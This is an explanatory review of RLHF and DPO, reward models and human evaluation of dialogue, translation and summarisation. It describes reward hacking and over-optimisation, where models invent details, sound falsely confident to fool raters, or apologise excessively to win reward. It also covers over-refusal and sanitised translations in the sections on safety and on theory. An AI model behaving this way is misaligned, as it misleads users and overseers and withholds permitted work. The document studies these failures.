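# Preference-optimised language models under human judgement: usefulness and safety in dialogue, translation and summarisation

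## What preference optimisation is and how its results are judged

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In preference optimisation, which comes later, people compare the model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to make outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

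*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later stages, gives only his name and dates in office.

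Preference optimisation accounts for only part of that change. Lambert divides the later training of today's models into fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference optimisation, which works mostly on style and on qualities that are hard to write as rules; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A finished assistant's good or bad results therefore cannot automatically be attributed to preference optimisation.

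### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a water company tells residents to boil their tap water until Friday while engineers repair a main. A model writes two summaries of the notice. Summary A includes the instruction to boil water until Friday. Summary B includes only the date the repair will finish, which is also Friday. An annotator reads the notice and both summaries and picks A.

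Annotators choose between outputs because people struggle to give them consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, so they asked for the best of four outputs instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

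The developers then train a reward model on these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number r for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is σ(2 − 1), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. This loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

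The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward of 2 therefore means that a summary is probably better than one with a reward of 1, not that it is good. The formula also assumes that every answer has one underlying score, which is a strong assumption when annotators want different things.

In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The RLHF objective is to maximise

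average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, x is a prompt and y is an answer that π writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as π moves away from π₀. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that value, a 200-token answer loses one reward point if each of its tokens is about 28% more probable under π than under π₀.

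There are two reasons to penalise movement away from π₀. First, the reward model learned from text written by a model close to π₀, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike that. Hard optimisation can therefore raise the reward while human judgement stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Second, Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that without the penalty the ideal model would always produce the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

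The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. If π₀ gave summaries A and B equal probability and A scores one point higher, the ideal model favours A by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. But computing Z means summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use.

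Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. That leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

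Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss over a set of chosen and rejected answers. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The model does not have to write new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still implicitly limits how far the model moves from π₀. Lambert recalls that for months after DPO appeared, no clearly important model used it, until a few teams discovered that it needed a lower learning rate.

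The shortcut does not change whose preferences the model is trained on. Korbak states that by "human preferences" he means those of the system's designers. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

### What "useful" and "safe" mean in each task

The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers still provide workable definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue. A helpful response follows the user's intention, answers the question they meant to ask, does not ramble, and asks for clarification when the request is too confusing. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological or social harm, and does not denigrate groups of people, give bad real-world advice, or include unrequested violence. Safety in dialogue is thus mainly about what the assistant says. Refusing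 a harmless request (over-refusal) is also a failure, but mostly of usefulness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing answers to train the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A useful summary gives the reader what matters in the source, briefly and clearly. It must also be faithful, meaning that it contains only what the source supports. Adding a fact from elsewhere makes a summary unfaithful, even if the fact is true. Safety depends on what happens to the person who reads the summary instead of the original. Summary B is the dangerous one because it leaves out the warning, although it contains nothing offensive or false.

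A useful translation conveys the original meaning in natural prose. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) study "critical errors", meaning translations that reverse a sentence's intent, distort its facts or introduce bias. In one English–German dataset they use, 8,937 of 155,511 training pairs (about 6%) are labelled as critical errors. The average quality score for the whole dataset could still look good despite these errors.

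Offensive wording is a poor sign of harm in translation and summarisation. If a witness reports a death threat, the translation has to contain a death threat. A translator does harm by adding insults or threats, or by leaving out ones that were in the original. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model can fail to carry such material over. It may refuse because of the content, add an unrequested warning, pass judgement on the people involved, or sanitise the text, completing the task but dropping or blurring the explicit details. Sanitising is probably the worst of these for a court, which can see a refusal but may not notice that details are missing.

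Refusals to translate can be arbitrary. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, returned nothing for 109 and 23 test sentences, or 0.55% and 0.12%. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. Small refusal rates matter more in a system like the one in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which translates posts so that a classifier can check them for toxicity. If the model declines to translate toxic posts, the classifier can't check them. Fine-tuning the model on translation lowered refusals in every language tested.

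### How programs score text

Expert human evaluation is expensive and slow, so developers rely heavily on automatic metrics. The oldest ones measure overlap with a reference, a translation or summary written by a person. BLEU counts matching runs of words, chrF counts matching runs of characters, and ROUGE measures similar overlap for summaries.

An invented example shows the weakness of scoring translations by word overlap. Suppose the reference translation is "The doctor told him to stop taking the tablets at once." One system produces "His physician said he must quit the pills immediately," and another produces "The doctor told him to start taking the tablets at once." The first is accurate, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference and no two-word sequence, so its plain BLEU score is 0 out of 100. The second reverses the doctor's instruction, but it shares ten of its eleven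 words with the reference and scores about 70.

Most specialists accept that overlap metrics are unreliable. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), the 2022 metrics competition at WMT, the field's main annual conference on machine translation, concluded that these metrics correlate poorly with human ratings and recommended using others instead. Yet *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) notes that chrF, an overlap metric, was among the strongest metrics in the 2025 round, so a single awkward example is not enough reason to dismiss them all.

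Trained metrics are neural networks fitted to human ratings of translations. Common examples are COMET, xCOMET and MetricX. They can treat "physician" and "doctor" as having the same meaning, but they were trained mainly on modern languages and news text. Their scales differ. MetricX-24 predicts error on a scale from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, so a lower score is better.

Quality estimation scores a translation using the source text, without a reference translation. CometKiwi is the reference-free counterpart of COMET, and MetricX-24 also has a reference-free variant. This matters for deployed systems, where users ask for translations that no person has made yet.

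An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. With GEMBA V2, for example, the judge marks the errors in a translation before giving a score from 0 to 100. A judge can work with or without a reference, and *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash both ways. LLM judges are especially common in dialogue, where an open question rarely has a reference answer. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that judges tend to favour their own output, and that a judge of translation has to be at least as competent in the target language as the model under test, which is doubtful for languages with little written data.

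A good metric has to tolerate rewording and still catch errors, and it is easy to build one that does only one of these. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* by changing one thing at a time in machine translations. This gave 1,031 pairs with a real error, such as "king" for "duke" or a missing subject, and 334 with a harmless variation, such as Chinese characters added after a name. Every metric scored the original translation higher than a version with its words shuffled. Every metric also handled some of the finer changes badly, though MetricX-24 did best overall. Classical Chinese is far from what these metrics were trained on, so the study is more useful as an example of how to test a metric than as evidence of how well one works on, say, German news.

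### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Any of these scores can serve as a training target. Researchers were already training translation systems on BLEU and summarisers on ROUGE before RLHF was applied to language models. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the optimised score rose, whether new human judges prefer the output, and whether the output is better for the person who uses it.

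A rise in the optimised score shows little more than that the training algorithm worked. For example, if a team trains a translation model to score well on COMET, a higher COMET score measures how well the team optimised COMET.

Human judgement is a better test, but the result depends on who judges. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it, because the model may have learned the quirks of the labelling process. For example, labellers preferred their summarisation model's output to summaries that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary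 was accurate.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The preferences therefore carried over to new people, although both groups came from the same vendors. These results leave open how reliable such ratings are.

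Whether an output is better for its user is the hardest question to answer, because the annotator is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the users wanted. They also began by asking labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because answering required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. Instead, they asked narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content.

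Summary B would pass that narrower test. If it were also better written than the other summary, an annotator who only skimmed the notice might well choose it. Summaries like B would then earn a higher reward, and new annotators who also skimmed the notice would agree with the choice, even though it would lead the resident to drink the water.

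## Annotation studies of how people rate usefulness

The form that annotators fill in affects whether they notice that Summary B has lost the boil-water warning. They can skim if they only have to choose the better summary, but they have to look for the warning if the form lists the facts that a good summary should contain. Researchers use several kinds of form, and each leaves different problems undetected.

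### From a single choice to a list of facts

Pairwise choice, which supplies the data for reward models, is the simplest way to rate usefulness. It is quick, but it does not record the reason for the choice. An annotator may have picked a summary because it included a warning or because it was well written.

Ratings by dimension record more because the annotator scores each output on several qualities, usually from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). SummEval, a well-known dataset of rated news summaries, uses coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, where "consistency" means faithfulness to the source. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 systems summarised 100 articles for the dataset, and that three experts and five crowd workers rated the 1,600 results. Summary B could score 5 for both fluency and consistency on these scales,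 and only a low score for relevance would reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues used a stricter procedure for RoSE, another dataset of human judgements of summaries. Annotators split the reference summary into "atomic content units", each a single fact, and check which units appear in the system's summary (*Revisiting the Gold Standard*, 2022). The score is the proportion of units that appear. According to *PreSumm* (2025), RoSE has over 22,000 summary-level annotations, covering 2,500 documents and 28 systems, and the method improves agreement between annotators.

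Suppose the reference for the water notice is "Residents must boil tap water until Friday while engineers repair a main." Its three units are that residents must boil their water, that they must do so until Friday, and that engineers are repairing a main. Summary A matches two of these and scores 0.67, while Summary B matches only the repair and scores 0.33.

That is the right order, but every unit counts equally. References in the largest part of RoSE have about 11 units each, so omitting one lowers a summary's score by about nine percentage points, whether it is a safety warning or someone's job title. An invented fact does not lower the score, because the formula counts only matches. The method also depends on the reference writer having chosen the right facts.

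### Marking errors in a translation

Translation researchers mostly ask annotators to mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error and label its severity (minor or major) and its category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula turns the marks into a score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the general weights as a one-point penalty for a minor error and a five-point penalty for a major one.

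Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out error categories and lets the annotator choose the score. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions, which define an error as minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it changes the meaning significantly or makes the text really hard to understand. After marking the errors, the annotator sets a slider between 0 and 100, labelled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100. A translation in the wrong language gets 0.

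In an invented example, a Spanish notice reads "Hiervan el agua del grifo hasta el viernes. La empresa repartirá agua embotellada en la plaza." This means "Boil tap water until Friday. The company will hand out bottled water in the square." A system translates it as "Boil tap water from Friday. The company will hand out bottled water in square."

Under either method, the annotator should mark "from" as a major error and the missing "the" as a minor one. The MQM score is then −5 − 1 = −6. The ESA score depends on the annotator. The instructions allow one annotator to choose 50 because most of the text is right, and another to choose 10 because a resident could drink unboiled water on Wednesday.

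MQM avoids that disagreement by fixing the penalty for each error, but a translation with six missing articles would also score −6. An ESA annotator can give the two translations very different scores.

Kocmi and colleagues expect ESA scores to be more robust than a bare rating from 0 to 100, because annotators mark the errors just before they give the score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) offers some support for this, finding that crowd workers' overall ratings tracked errors more closely when the workers had checked for those errors first. The order of the questions therefore affects the overall rating, and annotators who rate without checking for errors are likely to give them less weight.

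### How to measure agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same outputs match. The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of it, because annotators who nearly always give the same verdict will often match by luck. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, lists several measures that researchers use instead. One of them, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for luck:

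α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two annotators check ten summaries for invented facts and agree on eight. If they both flag four, both pass four, and each flag a different one of the remaining two, then two verdicts drawn at random from all twenty would differ 53% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. If they instead both pass eight and each flag a different one of the remaining two, they never agree on an error. Random verdicts would then differ only 19% of the time, and alpha is −0.06, even though raw agreement is still 80%.

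For numerical scores, alpha measures disagreement as the squared gap between two ratings, so it falls when one annotator is consistently stricter than another. If one annotator gives three translations 90, 60 and 30, and another gives them 70, 40 and 10, alpha is 0.76. Their Pearson correlation, which measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, is 1.

Agreement figures from different measures are not comparable. Hosking and colleagues use a third measure, Gwet's AC1, which gives much higher values when errors are rare. For the second version of the story above, AC1 is 0.76 and alpha is −0.06.

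### Agreement among translators at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers tested annotator agreement as part of their human evaluation. For each language pair judged with ESA, every annotator completed the same control task once, and Kocmi and colleagues calculated the average Pearson correlation between pairs of annotators. Two language pairs had only one annotator each, so they have no correlation. The table below gives the correlations for the other twelve, along with the lowest and highest average scores that any system, or the human translation, received in the full evaluation.

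| Language pair | Annotators | Agreement | Range of average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5–9.8 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5–88.4 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8–89.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 0.35 | 80.1–92.9 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 56.2–83.4 |
| English–Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 53.4–79.4 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 0.53 | 32.4–83.1 |
| English–Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 41.8–94.2 |
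| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8–90.3 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5–87.5 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7–94.9 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9–78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement. The difference in quality between the translations is a better predictor. Agreement is high where that difference is very large and low where it is small, except for English–Ukrainian.

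This is what one would expect from a correlation. If annotators make random errors of a fixed size, then

expected correlation = variance in true quality / (variance in true quality + variance of the errors)

If annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between two annotators' ratings is 0.80 when true quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.10 when that standard deviation is 5. The same annotators can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on how much true quality varies.

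Annotators probably found it easy to agree on Egyptian Arabic, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and nine of the 19 sets of translations averaged below 4 out of 100. Three annotators who recognise the wrong variety and follow the instruction to give it 0 will agree almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence that they could rank two good translations. The figure of 0.23 for Chinese means that one person's score for a single Chinese paragraph is a poor predictor of the next person's, though it doesn't mean that the annotators were careless.

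The Maasai results are harder to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the translations are largely unusable. But the professional human translation averaged only 9.6, and the annotators barely agreed with each other, so the low scores may partly reflect problems with the ratings.

The annotators' backgrounds also differed by language. Annotators for Chinese and Japanese were professional translators or linguists, those for Czech included researchers and students, and those for several other languages came from a paid crowd platform. Comparing agreement across languages therefore also means comparing different kinds of annotators.

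### The Serbian re-annotation

Serbian, which had middling agreement (0.57), is the only language whose official ratings someone checked in detail. Serbian speakers read both Cyrillic and Latin script and switch between them easily. The task asked for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in Latin script. A translation researcher found segments where annotators had highlighted every word as an error, apparently only because of the script. The scores for these segments were inconsistent, ranging from 10 to 90. Elsewhere, annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors.

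The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents, using the human translation and the output of eight systems. The share of words marked as errors fell from 76.6% to 14.7% for UvA-MT, whose output had been almost entirely in Latin script, and from 81.2% to 27.2% for CUNI-SFT, whose output had been entirely in Latin script.

The script had distorted the error marks badly and the overall scores somewhat less. CUNI-SFT came last both times. UvA-MT's average fell from 81.7 to 64.8, but the new annotator was also much harsher on some systems that had used Cyrillic. Claude 4, for instance, dropped from 85.9 to 63.2, slightly below UvA-MT.

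A customer who ordered Cyrillic could reasonably complain about receiving Latin script, so some penalty is fair. But marking every word as an error makes a good translation in the wrong script look the same as a bad one, even though a program can easily convert the script.

In the re-annotation, the researcher also highlighted passages that were translated exceptionally well, in natural idiom that kept the meaning, which error marking doesn't capture. These passages made up 5.7% of the words from GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official table, compared with 4.2% for the human translation and about 1% or less for half of the systems. However, only one person did the re-annotation, on 40 documents, so nobody knows how far a second expert would have agreed with it.

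### Experts and crowd workers on summaries

SummEval has ratings from both experts and crowd workers, so researchers can check whether the two kinds of rater are interchangeable. Cong and colleagues reanalysed the ratings with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is and allows for it:

log [ P(score c + 1) / P(score c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and τ is how hard it is to get from score c to c + 1. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, the stricter rater's odds of giving the same summary a 4 instead of a 3 are about 0.37 times the other's. Once the model has estimated each ρ, it can adjust for strictness, so a summary isn't rated as worse just because its rater was strict.

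With all eight raters, the model separated good summaries from bad ones quite reliably (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the choice of raters strongly affected how well the human quality estimates agreed with those of seven language models acting as judges. Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.41 when the human panel included the crowd workers and 0.69 when it contained only the three experts.

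The crowd workers therefore changed the result, but the comparison can't show why. They may have rated more randomly than the experts or consistently valued something else. The experts' agreement with language models doesn't prove that the experts were right, because both sets of ratings could favour qualities that ordinary readers don't value.

Agreement also depended on which quality was being rated. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings differed from the model's predictions and called a case hard if the gap was above the panel's median. For the human raters, 57% of coherence ratings were hard, compared with 51% for consistency and 43% for relevance. This makes some sense, since people can point to a missing fact more easily than they can agree on whether a paragraph is coherent.

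### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues tested what a single preference score leaves out. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some written by people and the rest by language models. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked.

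A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less. We can't tell from the study how people weigh harm, because fewer than 1% of the texts had an error of that type.

Part of the reason is probably that anyone can see when a model has refused, whereas checking a fact takes the effort of looking it up. Agreement between annotators (by Gwet's AC1) was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

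Annotators also showed a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. They seem to have decided first that the response was bad and then looked for faults that supported that judgement.

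In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound either cautious or authoritative. They then compared the share of responses that crowd workers flagged for factual errors with the share that the researchers themselves flagged after careful checking.

| Hidden instruction | Flagged by crowd workers | Flagged by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
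| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the responses became more confident, crowd workers flagged fewer errors while the researchers found more. The cautious responses probably had fewer real errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked 300 responses, or about 60 for each of the five instructions they tried, and they knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap between 2% and 25% is too large for a few disputed cases to explain. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but there is less reason to think readers' tendency to trust a confident tone has changed.

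Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive responses seemed and their overall quality ratings, though good answers may also sound more assured. If a confident tone itself raises ratings, preference optimisation will teach models to sound confident. The study found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, the only model they included for its RLHF training. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but they call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

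### What more raters can fix

Some disagreement is noise. An annotator is tired, misreads a sentence, or moves the slider to 70 when they might as well have chosen 60. More ratings reduce this kind of error. If two people's scores correlate at r, a standard formula predicts that the average of k people's scores will correlate with the average of another k at

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For English–Chinese, where r is 0.23, averages of two people's scores would correlate at 0.37 and averages of ten people's at 0.75. Averaging over many texts also helps. Each system at WMT25 received about 400 judgements, so a random error of 25 points on each would shift its average by a point or so. An evaluation can therefore compare whole systems fairly well even when its scores for single paragraphs are close to useless.

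All of this assumes that the errors are independent. A thousand crowd workers who trust confident prose will agree on the wrong answer, which raises their agreement score. The same happens when annotators all mark down the Latin script. Hosking and colleagues suggest remedies including trained and better-motivated annotators. Giving annotators a specific thing to check, as RoSE does, should also help.

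Other disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. *Bridging the Gap* warns that even groups of experts may not agree with each other. One sign of such a difference is that raters give the same judgements when asked again but still differ from one another. Adding raters will measure such a split more precisely but will not reduce it.

Suppose 60% of readers firmly prefer short summaries and 40% firmly prefer detailed ones. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every reader were almost indifferent and chose the short summary 60% of the time, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two situations. Optimisation then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the starting model wrote both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal model under the RLHF objective writes about 57 short summaries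 for every detailed one, and the 40% who wanted detail almost never get it.

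## Theory and simulation of optimising against an imperfect score

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, a reward model would learn their judgement from a limited number of comparisons, so it would score some outputs wrongly. Optimising against those scores favours outputs that are scored too highly as well as those that are good.

Suppose annotators usually preferred the longer of two summaries of a public notice because it included more of the facts. A reward model could learn to give longer summaries higher scores. Optimising against it would help at first, since a 40-word summary has more room than a 15-word one for a warning to boil water. At 200 words, padding would hide the warning, but the reward would still be rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

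### A large reward model in place of the human

Finding the point where further optimisation starts to make answers worse takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the rationale that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating a person.

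Gao and colleagues optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model, but the returned answers have a different distribution from the model's ordinary output. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n.

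If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how sharply the curve bends down. The table below uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
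| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The best of 24 million answers is no better here than a single answer picked at random, although its proxy score is far higher. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both values.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. Their test of the best-of-n curve was fair, because they chose the curve using n up to 1,000 and then checked it up to 60,000.

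Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model five times as large as another reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty, like stopping early, limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. This last result may depend on the training settings.

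### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of each extra proxy point that is real is, on average,

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. For it to fall, the proxy's errors would have to get worse as outputs move away from those it was trained on, as they do with the padded summary. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of β.

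*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

The gold score has fallen in some later experiments and levelled off in others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, or lists of criteria, as the proxy. In its medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

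Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead, which they attribute to their KL penalty. They measured how much of the proxy gain was illusory with

1 − (rise in gold score / rise in proxy score)

This came to between 0.41 and 0.66 at the end of training, so roughly half of the apparent improvement was not real.

Their two proxies, built on Qwen and Llama models, each agreed with the gold labels on about 80% of held-out pairs, but language models trained against them went wrong in opposite ways. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. A reward model's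 accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what a language model will learn from it.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still fits the language model to a limited set of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

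Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak limit on KL, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the study is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than for any exact formula.

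Rafailov and colleagues blame the DPO objective for being under-constrained. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose training cuts the chosen answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.01. The loss improves, but 0.14 of the probability has moved to other answers, possibly ones that nobody compared. Some of this movement is useful, since win rates at first rose as the preferred answers became less probable.

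Developers cannot easily spot the turning point from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how much the output distribution changes, but not how large the reward model's error on a single answer can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this matters if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare.

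Suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/t² of producing a worthless answer that scores t, and its other answers score about zero. Suppose training then raises that probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 to the average reward. If t is 1,000, the trained model gives the worthless answer 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. If t is a million, it gives that answer once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence is about 0.00015. The reward gain is the same in both cases, but in the second the KL penalty is almost zero and the other 99.999% of answers are no better than before.

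This method fails when the tail is light. If the initial probability is exp(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10, however large t is.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. But they think errors are not independent of quality in practice. In the padded summary, for example, the reward model's error grows as the summary gets worse.

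They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen so far. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

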